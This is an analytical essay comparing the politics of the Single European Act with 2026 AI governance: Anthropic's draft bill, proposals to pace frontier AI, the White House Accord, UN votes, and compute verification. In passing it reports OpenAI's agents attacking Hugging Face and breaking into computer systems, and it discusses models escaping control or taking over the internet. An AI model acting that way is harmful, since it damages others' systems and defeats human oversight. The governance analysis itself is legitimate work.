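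The exporter would accept the strict common rule, which saves it 16 million, but would lobby for the lenient one, which saves it 22 million. The firm that sells only at home saves nothing under either rule and faces new competitors, so it would probably oppose both.

The exporter would accept only so much strictness. If the strict rule required an extra part costing 30 in every machine, the exporter would pay another 18 million, bringing its total to 26 million, and it would rather keep the twelve national rules. Compliance costs make firms want uniform rules and accept some strictness to get them, but they do not make firms want strictness itself.

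Cowles thinks that the Round Table and other large companies were partly responsible for the Commission's decision in the 1990s not to pursue stronger rules on workers' rights. The public still got strict product rules in some areas because governments and the Commission asked for them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

American AI developers face a version of the exporter's problem at home, since California and other states have passed their own AI laws. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). Four months later Politico published a confidential draft bill that would override some state laws. Anthropic had been showing the draft to congressional offices.

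Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer periodically. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

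Those thresholds resemble the ones in SB 53, a California law. But SB 53 uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and disclose, whereas the draft would use them to decide when the government may act, which is much more favourable to developers.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the company's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests prevailed over its stated concerns. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that a few offices had asked what Anthropic's published proposals might look like as law, and the draft was written for them. He said it left out slowing development partly because the idea was too new to put into legislative language.

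In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, because legislators treat a draft bill as what its sponsor wants and compromise from there. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic did agree to rewrite the passage on state laws.

The draft is close to what one would expect from the washing-machine example, with a single, fairly lenient rule in place of many different ones. Anthropic may also have thought that a modest bill had a better chance of passing. But that would be a strange choice at a time when its chief executive was publicly asking for much more.

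### Calls to slow down

The public campaign began in July 2026, when employees of several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually had 1,171 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

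They wanted governments to have the option to slow AI development because they thought that AI systems might soon do most AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also explained that no company would slow down alone, because each company and each country is under competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown what badly aligned agents might do in large numbers. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

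His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

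Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This step makes a company easier to watch but does not slow it down. The sacrifice comes in the second step, and Amodei made that conditional on others taking part. He expected a coordinated slowdown to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". He also warned that some forms of coordination would need government help for legal reasons. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can be prosecuted as a cartel.

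Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should set its own speed, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A leading company may well favour a rule that preserves the current ranking.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the proposal into an outline for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

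David Sacks, who advises Donald Trump on AI, called this plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, often by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. The charge has some merit for the audits, because paying evaluators 10 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue at a company earning 50 billion but 10% at a start-up earning 100 million.

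The charge that a company is writing rules to suit itself has less force against the waiting period, which would first delay whichever company had the strongest model and let the others catch up. Anthropic's draft bill, which would replace several laws with a milder one, is better evidence for that charge than the plan Sacks was attacking.

Anthropic has also unilaterally accepted a delay in its own training, which Amodei disclosed in his November essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). So a company can show restraint despite competition, at least if it is ahead. But Anthropic was also preparing to go public, with a possible valuation above $2 trillion, and investors at that price would expect it to stay ahead.

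### Why a company will not slow down alone

A common rule that lowers compliance costs benefits a washing-machine exporter even if no competitor changes its behaviour. But an AI developer that slows down under a limit on development falls behind its competitors unless they slow down too.

Suppose two developers, A and B, lead the field, and each can slow down to make its models safer or race to release better ones. The numbers are again invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

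| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. Both would prefer to slow and get 3 each, but a promise to slow down doesn't change the payoffs, so each has a reason to break it.

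Suppose an outside evaluator watches both companies. If one of them races in secret, the evaluator finds out with probability *d* and warns the other in time for it to speed up again, so the outcome is again worth 1 to each. Cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, which is more than cheating is worth once *d* is above one-third. The cheat's only punishment is losing its head start, so this doesn't require a court or a fine.

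If the evaluator catches four cheats in five, the payoffs become:

| | B slows | B races in secret |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| A races in secret | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to slow down if it expects B to do the same. If A is sure that B will race, it still does slightly better by racing, so verification makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. But with these numbers, A does better to slow down as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that B will keep its word. If the evaluator caught only half of all cheats, A would need to think B was more likely than not to keep its word.

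How quickly evaluators catch cheating matters as much as how often they catch it. If a company that cheats has already built a lead worth 3.5 by the time the evaluator reports it, and keeps that lead after being exposed, it always does better by cheating, even if the evaluator never misses a case. This is the best argument for embedding evaluators in a company rather than having them visit once a year. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment, but a periodic assessment might begin months after the danger appeared.

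The evaluator also has to report its findings to someone who can respond. A confidential report to A's board does not reassure B. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, addressed this by linking the companies' responses. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers would be told and would pause related work too. A company that found a danger would then have less reason to hide it, because reporting it would not let a competitor take the lead.

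European steelmakers had tried something similar shortly before the Single European Act. In the late 1970s they agreed to limit output because they were producing more steel than they could sell. The voluntary agreement collapsed in 1980 after the German producer Klöckner refused to go along with it. The Commission, with Davignon in charge of industry, then imposed compulsory quotas, sent inspectors and fined companies that exceeded them. Some quotas lasted until 1988. The Commission could check compliance by counting tonnes of steel, whereas an evaluator at an AI company has to judge whether a training run will produce a much stronger model.

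Some people think the difficulty is exaggerated. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) notes that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, all say that AI poses a huge risk, and asks what stops them from talking to one another. Four people who meet repeatedly can indeed build trust in ways that the table leaves out. But by early December, nearly three months after Amodei's September essay, the four had agreed publicly on the need to slow down without agreeing to do so, and their companies had signed a promise to check themselves.

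### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta circulated the draft after discussing the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Xi Jinping.

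The companies promised to introduce internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and have a committee of board members review the results. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means that it carries no penalties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a sentence allowing that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into "laws and regulations".

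The signatories and the White House interpreted that sentence differently. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took him to mean that the job was done. A voluntary pledge can prepare the way for a law by letting companies practice complying, or it can give Congress an excuse not to pass one.

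The original document contained no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House announced five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
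| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum in-house standards for those controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did in July.

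Like Cockfield's White Paper, the timetable breaks a vague aim into steps whose completion outsiders can check. But most of its dates are for hiring people and holding meetings, whereas Cockfield's were for adopting laws. A company could meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined any models. The timetable has no deadline for finishing the audit, and each company writes its own minimum standards.

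In terms of the payoff table, the Accord might raise the chance of detecting an unsafe practice, but it does little about racing. The signatories did not agree to slow down, so an auditor who found one of them racing would have no breach to report. Nvidia could sign easily for another reason, since its chip sales to the other developers grow when they race.

### Companies that gain by staying out

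Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the Accord was agreed, but their companies did not sign it. The companies lost no customers by declining, because members can't sell in any market that is closed to outsiders. If the Accord persuades Congress that the industry can police itself, Microsoft and Amazon will benefit too, without having made the promises.

An outsider could gain much more from a real slowdown. Suppose the participating companies are six months ahead of a competitor that ignores the agreement, and both would otherwise improve at the same rate. If the companies wait 75 days before each new generation of models, in the middle of Amodei's proposed range, they lose 150 days of their lead over two generations and the rest by the third.

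In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) makes a related objection on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. On this view, a domestic slowdown can only provide time to arrange an international one. Amodei's own plan includes talks with China, but he says little about them in his November essay.

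Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical parameters that make a model work, so anyone with suitable computers can download, run and alter it. An embedded evaluator could still inspect such a model during training, but after release the developer cannot monitor how people use it, restore safeguards that users have removed, or recall it. A rule requiring developers to do these things would in effect ban open-weight releases, while companies that keep their models on their own servers could comply at some expense.

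Open-weight developers therefore have reason to oppose some uniform rules that closed developers could accept. They may also benefit when closed developers slow down, because customers who want newer models can switch to open-weight ones. Several earn their money from other products, such as cloud services, and can afford to give their models away to attract users. A government could forbid companies in its territory to use an unapproved model, but it would struggle to stop individuals from copying one already on the internet.

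The common market had outsiders too. Gyllenhammar, who founded the Round Table, spent years campaigning for the market even though Volvo's home country, Sweden, did not join the European Union until 1995. Volvo could gain from the new rules by building cars that met them, whereas an AI company outside a slowdown would gain by ignoring it.

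## Majority voting and binding law

A company planning for 1992 had to believe that ministers would pass the laws on Cockfield's list and that governments would apply even those they had voted against. The Single European Act made the laws easier to pass by adding a voting rule to a legal order that already worked. It did very little to make governments apply them, because the Court of Justice had largely settled that question in the 1960s. International bodies that deal with AI have voting rules but no such legal order, and two votes or near-votes in November 2026 show how much difference that makes.

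### What Article 100a covered

The Single European Act kept the unanimity rule in Article 100 of the Treaty of Rome but added Article 100a, which let ministers use a qualified majority for measures "which have as their object the establishment and functioning of the internal market". Because the article defined these measures by their purpose rather than their subject, it could cover toys, machinery and food labels.

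The second paragraph of Article 100a kept tax, the free movement of persons and "the rights and interests of employed persons" under unanimity. A rewritten Article 99 also required unanimity for value added tax and excise duties. Britain charged no value added tax on food or children's clothes and did not want other member states to be able to end that by majority vote. The free movement of persons touched on immigration and border checks.

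These exceptions had gaps. The Act set a qualified majority for Article 49, on workers taking jobs in other member states, even though the movement of persons was one of the exceptions. It also created Article 118a, which allowed majority votes on health and safety at work, although the boundary between workers' safety and their rights was unclear. Ministers could loosen controls on capital flows to and from the rest of the world by qualified majority but needed unanimity to tighten them again.

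The treaty article a law was based on determined the voting rule, so institutions fought over which article to use. In 1989 ministers unanimously passed a law on waste from titanium dioxide factories under the environment article, which required unanimity. The Commission sued. In 1991 the Court annulled the law because it belonged under Article 100a, which allowed majority voting, so ministers could not keep their vetoes by passing a market law under a different article.

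Countries with strict standards worried that a majority would vote for lax ones. The Act required the Commission to start from a high level of protection in its proposals on health, safety, consumers and the environment. If a government still found the adopted standard too weak, Article 100a(4) let it apply its own rules on grounds such as health, public security or the environment. The government had to notify the Commission, which had to check that the rules were not a disguised restriction on trade. Another state that suspected abuse could go to the Court without the usual preliminary steps.

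The wording does not limit this right to governments that lost the vote, and lawyers argued over whether a state could introduce new rules under it or only keep old ones. Pierre Pescatore, a former judge of the Court, called the Act a serious danger to the common market because he thought its escape clauses were so wide. He was too pessimistic. One of the few tests concerned pentachlorophenol, a toxic wood preservative. A 1991 law allowed products to contain up to 0.1% of it, while Germany allowed a tenth as much. The Commission approved the German limit, France sued, and in 1994 the Court annulled the approval because the Commission had not explained it properly. The Court added that a state could not apply its stricter rule until the Commission had confirmed it. The Commission then approved the German rule again and gave its reasons.

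### Fifty-four votes out of seventy-six

Each minister cast a block of votes that depended loosely on the size of the country.

| Member states | Votes each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| France, Italy, United Kingdom, West Germany | 10 | 40 |
| Spain | 8 | 8 |
| Belgium, Greece, Netherlands, Portugal | 5 | 20 |
| Denmark, Ireland | 3 | 6 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 2 |
| All twelve | | 76 |

A law needed 54 of the 76 votes (71%) to pass, so opponents needed 23 to block it.

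The six founding members had 42 votes between them. With Spain's 8 and Portugal's 5, they had 55 and could pass a law against the opposition of Britain, Greece, Denmark and Ireland, which together had 21. Britain, Denmark and Greece, the three governments that lost the vote at Milan, had only 18.

If Britain, West Germany and Denmark opposed a law, their 23 votes left the other nine states with 53, one short of the 54 needed to pass it. If Luxembourg replaced Denmark, the opponents would have only 22 votes and lose. Two large states therefore needed at least one more ally to block a law, and Luxembourg alone was not enough. An abstention had the same effect as a vote against, because it did not count towards the 54.

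*The Inclusiveness of European Decision Rules* (König and Bräuninger, 1998) measures a rule by the share of possible coalitions that can pass a law. Twelve states can split into supporters and opponents in 4,096 ways. Only one of these passes a law under unanimity, but 402 do under the 54-vote rule, just under 10%. The measure treats every split as equally likely, which is unrealistic because the Commission wrote proposals to win votes. Still, it shows how much easier it became to build a coalition and how often a state could expect to be left out of one.

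Governments had disagreed about how far to go. According to an account that König and Bräuninger relay, Britain and Denmark wanted to keep unanimity, a group of southern states and Ireland preferred a simple majority, and West Germany, France and the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) wanted and got a rule in between. König and Bräuninger suggest that large states received extra votes to compensate them for gaining less from open markets, but the Treaty of Rome had already given large states more votes in 1957, long before the negotiations over the 1992 programme.

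### Why governments obeyed laws they had voted against

In 1960 the Dutch haulage company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged it a duty of 8%. The duty had been 3% when the Treaty of Rome took effect, and Article 12 of the treaty forbade governments to raise duties on one another's goods. The company sought a refund, but the Dutch, Belgian and West German governments all argued against letting it rely on the treaty in a national court. Under ordinary international law they would have had a strong case, because a treaty is a promise between states, and it is up to another state to complain if one of them breaks it.

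The Court ruled for the company in 1963. It held that the Community was a new kind of legal order whose members had limited their own sovereignty. It also held that a clear and unconditional prohibition such as Article 12 gave individuals rights that national judges had to protect, a principle known as direct effect.

It left open what a judge should do if parliament later passed a conflicting law. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who owned shares in an electricity company, refused to pay a bill of less than 2,000 lire after Italy nationalised the industry. He argued that nationalisation broke the treaty. The Italian government replied that an Italian judge had to apply the more recent Italian law. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964) the Court held that Community law came first, since otherwise any state could free itself from an obligation by passing a new law, and the treaty would mean different things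 in different countries. This rule, called primacy, remained in force after the case, although Costa did not get the nationalisation reversed.

Most of the laws on Cockfield's list were directives, which set a result and a deadline and leave each parliament to write the national law. A government that had lost the vote might have written nothing. The Court had addressed this problem in 1979, in the case of Tullio Ratti, an Italian manufacturer who labelled his solvents as a Community directive required. Italy had missed the deadline for adopting the directive and prosecuted him under its old labelling law. The Court ruled that Italy could not punish someone for following the directive once the deadline had passed. Ratti had also relied on a similar directive for varnishes, but he could not use that one as a defence because its deadline had not yet arrived.

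The Commission could also take a government to the Court under Article 169, after writing to it and then issuing a formal opinion. Other member states could sue under Article 170, but seldom did, because they wanted to avoid a quarrel. A government that lost had to comply, but the Court could not fine it until the Maastricht Treaty took effect in November 1993.

Member states did not always obey Community law. France kept its restrictions on British lamb for about a year after the Court condemned them in September 1979, and lifted them only when the Community agreed on a common policy for lamb. National judges also took time to accept the primacy of Community law. Italy's constitutional court did not let ordinary judges set aside conflicting Italian laws until 1984, and France's highest administrative court resisted until 1989, two years after the Act took effect.

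Britain eventually applied a law on working hours that it had not voted for and had challenged in court. In November 1993 ministers used Article 118a to pass a directive limiting the average working week to 48 hours. Britain abstained, and the other eleven states had 66 votes, far more than they needed. Britain then sued, arguing that the others had disguised an employment law as a safety law to get around its veto. In 1996 the Court upheld almost all of the directive, striking out only a sentence about Sunday rest. A new British government put the directive into national law in 1998, nearly two years late.

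Governments applied laws they had voted against even though they faced almost no punishment for refusing. One reason was that a British or Italian minister who defied the European Court of Justice would often have had to defy judges at home too, which is much harder than ignoring a foreign tribunal. Governments also expected to win other votes and wanted the losers to apply those laws.

Van Gend en Loos had a customs bill and Ratti faced prosecution, so each also had a reason to pay a lawyer. Thousands of firms with similar incentives watched over the internal market, though nobody employed them to do it. A breach of a limit on AI training would seldom give anyone such a reason to go to court. If a developer secretly trained a model that an agreement forbade, no importer would have a shipment held at a border, and the people at risk might not know about the model until something had gone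 wrong.

### Consensus in Geneva

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are the part of AI governance that most resembles the Community before 1985. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework convention with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

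By the autumn of 2026 a draft existed and many states wanted to use it. The parties had asked a group of government experts in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025, 42 countries declared the experts' text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 the number had passed 70, and the experts agreed on their set of elements that month. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for the parties' annual meeting that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026).

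The parties met in Geneva from 16 November. Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published a count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The headline somewhat overstates support, since JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the count as covering states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. If all 98 states were parties to the convention, they would make up 77% of its membership, a larger share than the Council needed to pass a law.

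At the UN talks on AI weapons, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war were enough. On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting, called this a "significant step forward", and it does go beyond the experts' earlier mandate. But Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and the deadline put no pressure on a government that could say no. The European Community's 1980 deadline for monetary union had failed in the same way.

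A majority vote would have started the negotiations, but it would not have bound the United States or Russia, because a protocol applies only to states that accept it. The precedent is the landmine ban. The convention's parties agreed only on fairly modest limits in 1996, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed a complete ban in December 1997. More than 150 states joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. The ban changed what many armies did, including some that had used mines heavily, so agreements of this kind can be worthwhile. For frontier AI, however, an agreement without the two countries that build nearly all the models would leave most of the problem unaddressed.

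### A majority in New York

The following week, the Second Committee of the UN General Assembly, which by contrast decides by majority, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The committee handles economic questions and includes every member state. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) attributes these figures to the UN's press release of 25 November, *Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade*. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, gives 42 abstentions, but it relies on a Russian diplomat's account.

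The draft supports the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue and affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI. According to RAPSI, the draft also calls for the transfer of technology to poorer countries and for stronger "digital sovereignty", meaning a state's control over its own data and systems. The objections concerned the drafting and timing more than any duty the text might create. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the substantive discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poor countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue.

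The full Assembly was due to vote in December. Its approval would not oblige anyone to transfer technology, because under the UN Charter the Assembly can only recommend action to governments on such matters. The Security Council can bind every member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

The committee's rule also sets a lower threshold than the Council's did. It ignores abstentions, so the draft won 58% of the votes that counted, although its 79 supporters were only 43% of the governments that took part. Under a rule like the Community's, where an abstention helps the opponents, the draft would have needed about 130 supporters. Governments can accept a low threshold when losing a vote has no consequences for them. If the text had been binding, the 57 opponents would have fought much harder, and many of the 47 that abstained might have joined them.

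Majorities in the Assembly have real power over the UN itself. AP (2026) reported that the Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over strong American objections. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, according to the UN, but could not stop the appointments, and the panel began work. A majority can therefore create an institution, choose its members and give it a task, but it cannot make a frontier developer give that institution access.

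The Assembly's earlier vote on AI and nuclear weapons illustrates the limit. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight over the command systems of nuclear weapons. The UN records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Joe Biden had affirmed a similar principle with Xi Jinping at their meeting in Lima in 2024. It was apparently easier to accept the principle in a bilateral meeting than to take it as an instruction from a majority. (That was also a different administration.)

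Without courts, a consensus rule tends to produce a text that every important state can accept, but it may contain little. A majority rule produces a clearer text, but the states it most needs to restrain can ignore it. The two AI resolutions of 2024 avoided a split because they were non-binding and general, and the Assembly adopted both by consensus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. By November 2026 governments could not reach consensus even on a text about support for bodies they had already agreed to create.

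### How the Montreal Protocol binds a minority

An international treaty can bind states that lose a vote even if no court enforces it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which governments signed two months after the Act took effect, is the best-known example.

The original treaty required its richer members to freeze their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and to halve it by 1998. The parties can go further in two ways. To add a new chemical, they must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. To tighten the limits on a chemical already listed, they can adopt an "adjustment". They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. The adjustment then binds every party, without ratification, six months after the UN formally notifies them.

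In 1987 the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. A reform agreed in 1990 replaced that condition with a requirement that the majority include more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the others. Suppose 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote, so that an adjustment needs 100 votes. The developing countries could supply all 100, but the adjustment would still fail without at least 26 developed countries. It would also fail if all 50 developed countries and only 50 developing ones supported it, because it needs at least 51 developing countries.

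The parties have used adjustments several times. In 1990 they replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996. They reached consensus every time and never had to vote. The voting rule can still matter, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to bargain for better terms while it can, whereas in Geneva a government could just wait.

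Several conditions made this tolerable. States accepted the voting rule when they ratified the treaty, so an outvoted state had at least consented to the procedure. The power was narrow, covering the amounts and dates for listed chemicals, and there was no dispute over what a tonne of CFCs was. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, which it expected to replace with more expensive products. The ban on trade with non-members made it costly to stay out, and the fund for developing countries reduced their cost of joining. A party that could not accept an adjustment could also withdraw on a year's notice once it had been bound for four years.

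Some treaties make it easier for outvoted members to opt out of a decision. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling. Its treaty lets members ignore such a decision if they object in time, and Norway, which objected, still hunts whales.

The Montreal Protocol does not bind national courts as Community law did. In 2006 an American appeals court heard a challenge to the amount of methyl bromide, a pesticide, that the government had allowed farmers to use. Environmental campaigners argued that this amount broke the parties' decisions on exemptions. The court held that those decisions were not law that American judges could enforce. Such decisions differ in kind from adjustments, but the outcome was almost the opposite of that in *Van Gend en Loos*, because private plaintiffs relied on an international commitment against their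 own government and lost.

### An adjustable limit for AI

An AI treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol would need to regulate something countable, and the usual candidate is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change that figure without a new law. A treaty could require testing for models above a threshold and let the parties lower that threshold by vote.

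They would need to do so often. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, and that the treaty starts with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Three years later, a developer could build an equally capable model with an eighth as many operations, 1.25 × 10²⁵, and escape the rule. Ratification is too slow for that. The parties to the Montreal Protocol amended it in 2016 to cover a group of powerful greenhouse gases, but the United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022. In this example, a six-year delay would leave the AI threshold 64 times too high.

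A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it, while two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they can do. The parties would therefore be adjusting a rough proxy for capability, and some developers would get around it, for example by using less computing power in training and more when the model answers questions. A treaty could list test results instead, but the parties would first need to agree on the tests.

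Deciding who could outvote whom is harder. If the treaty copied the double majority and required more than half of the countries with frontier developers, that group might contain only the United States and China. Each would then have a veto, because a majority of two requires both. If the group also included countries that make chips or host large data centres, it might have ten members, and six could outvote either power. This would make the treaty more useful, but neither the United States nor China would be likely to sign it.

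The parties could limit the majority's power to make it acceptable. They might let a majority lower the threshold by no more than half in any year, and only for duties to notify and test. Any limit on training itself would require unanimity. Governments in 1986 similarly kept taxes and workers' rights out of Article 100a. A clause letting states keep stricter rules would be easy to include, because one country's extra caution does little harm to the others. It might also reassure the EU, which could take part without weakening the AI Act.

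### Verification in place of a court

When a member state broke Community law, the Court established the facts, declared the breach and told the government what to do. A treaty without a court needs some other way to establish the facts. Verification lets the other parties stop supplying a state that cheats, or stop restraining themselves, before they have lost too much, though it does not make that state comply.

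The Montreal Protocol's parties report each year how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they make, import and export. A committee of ten parties reviews the reports and recommends what to do about a country that doesn't comply. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for phasing out CFCs. The parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and supported foreign funding to close the factories that made them, and Russia stopped production a few years later. The parties treated noncompliance more as a problem to fix than as a crime, which probably encouraged Russia to admit it.

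It is easier to rely on countries to report honestly when their reports can be checked independently. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US government's atmospheric research agency, and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China without needing permission to inspect factories, because the gas had drifted across the border and appeared in air samples from South Korea and Japan. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again within a couple of years.

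A large data centre uses a great deal of electricity and is visible from space, but inspectors could not tell from either fact whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. They would need evidence from the chips themselves. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, while developers keep records of their training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training run to check that the snapshots matched the records.

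Sampling works well if the inspectors can reach every chip. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and a developer uses 1% of them for a secret run. A single check misses the run 99% of the time, but the chance that 100 checks all miss it is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 300 checks, which cover only 0.3% of the chips, it falls to about 5%. The inspectors would also have to trust that the chips' records of their work are accurate, which is hard when each government suspects the other of tampering with hardware.

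The calculation fails completely for undeclared chips. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, when they regularly visited declared sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. An AI agreement would therefore need to track where advanced chips go after they leave the factory. This is feasible for new chips because so few plants can make them, but much harder for the millions already sold.

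An international AI agreement would also need a rule for cases where one government suspects a hidden site in another's territory. Under a consensus rule, the suspected government could block the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request an inspection on another's territory at short notice, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. On paper, this is one of the strongest voting rules in any arms treaty. But no government requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even though several accused others of cheating, perhaps because a search that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser and invited a request in return.

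## What the Act changed, measured

The Single European Act's measured effects on lawmaking and economic growth are smaller than its reputation suggests. People who credit the Act with restarting Europe usually mean that the Community began to pass laws faster and that its economy grew faster as a result. Political scientists have tested the first claim on thousands of proposals, and economists have argued about the second since before the 1992 deadline.

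### Days from proposal to law

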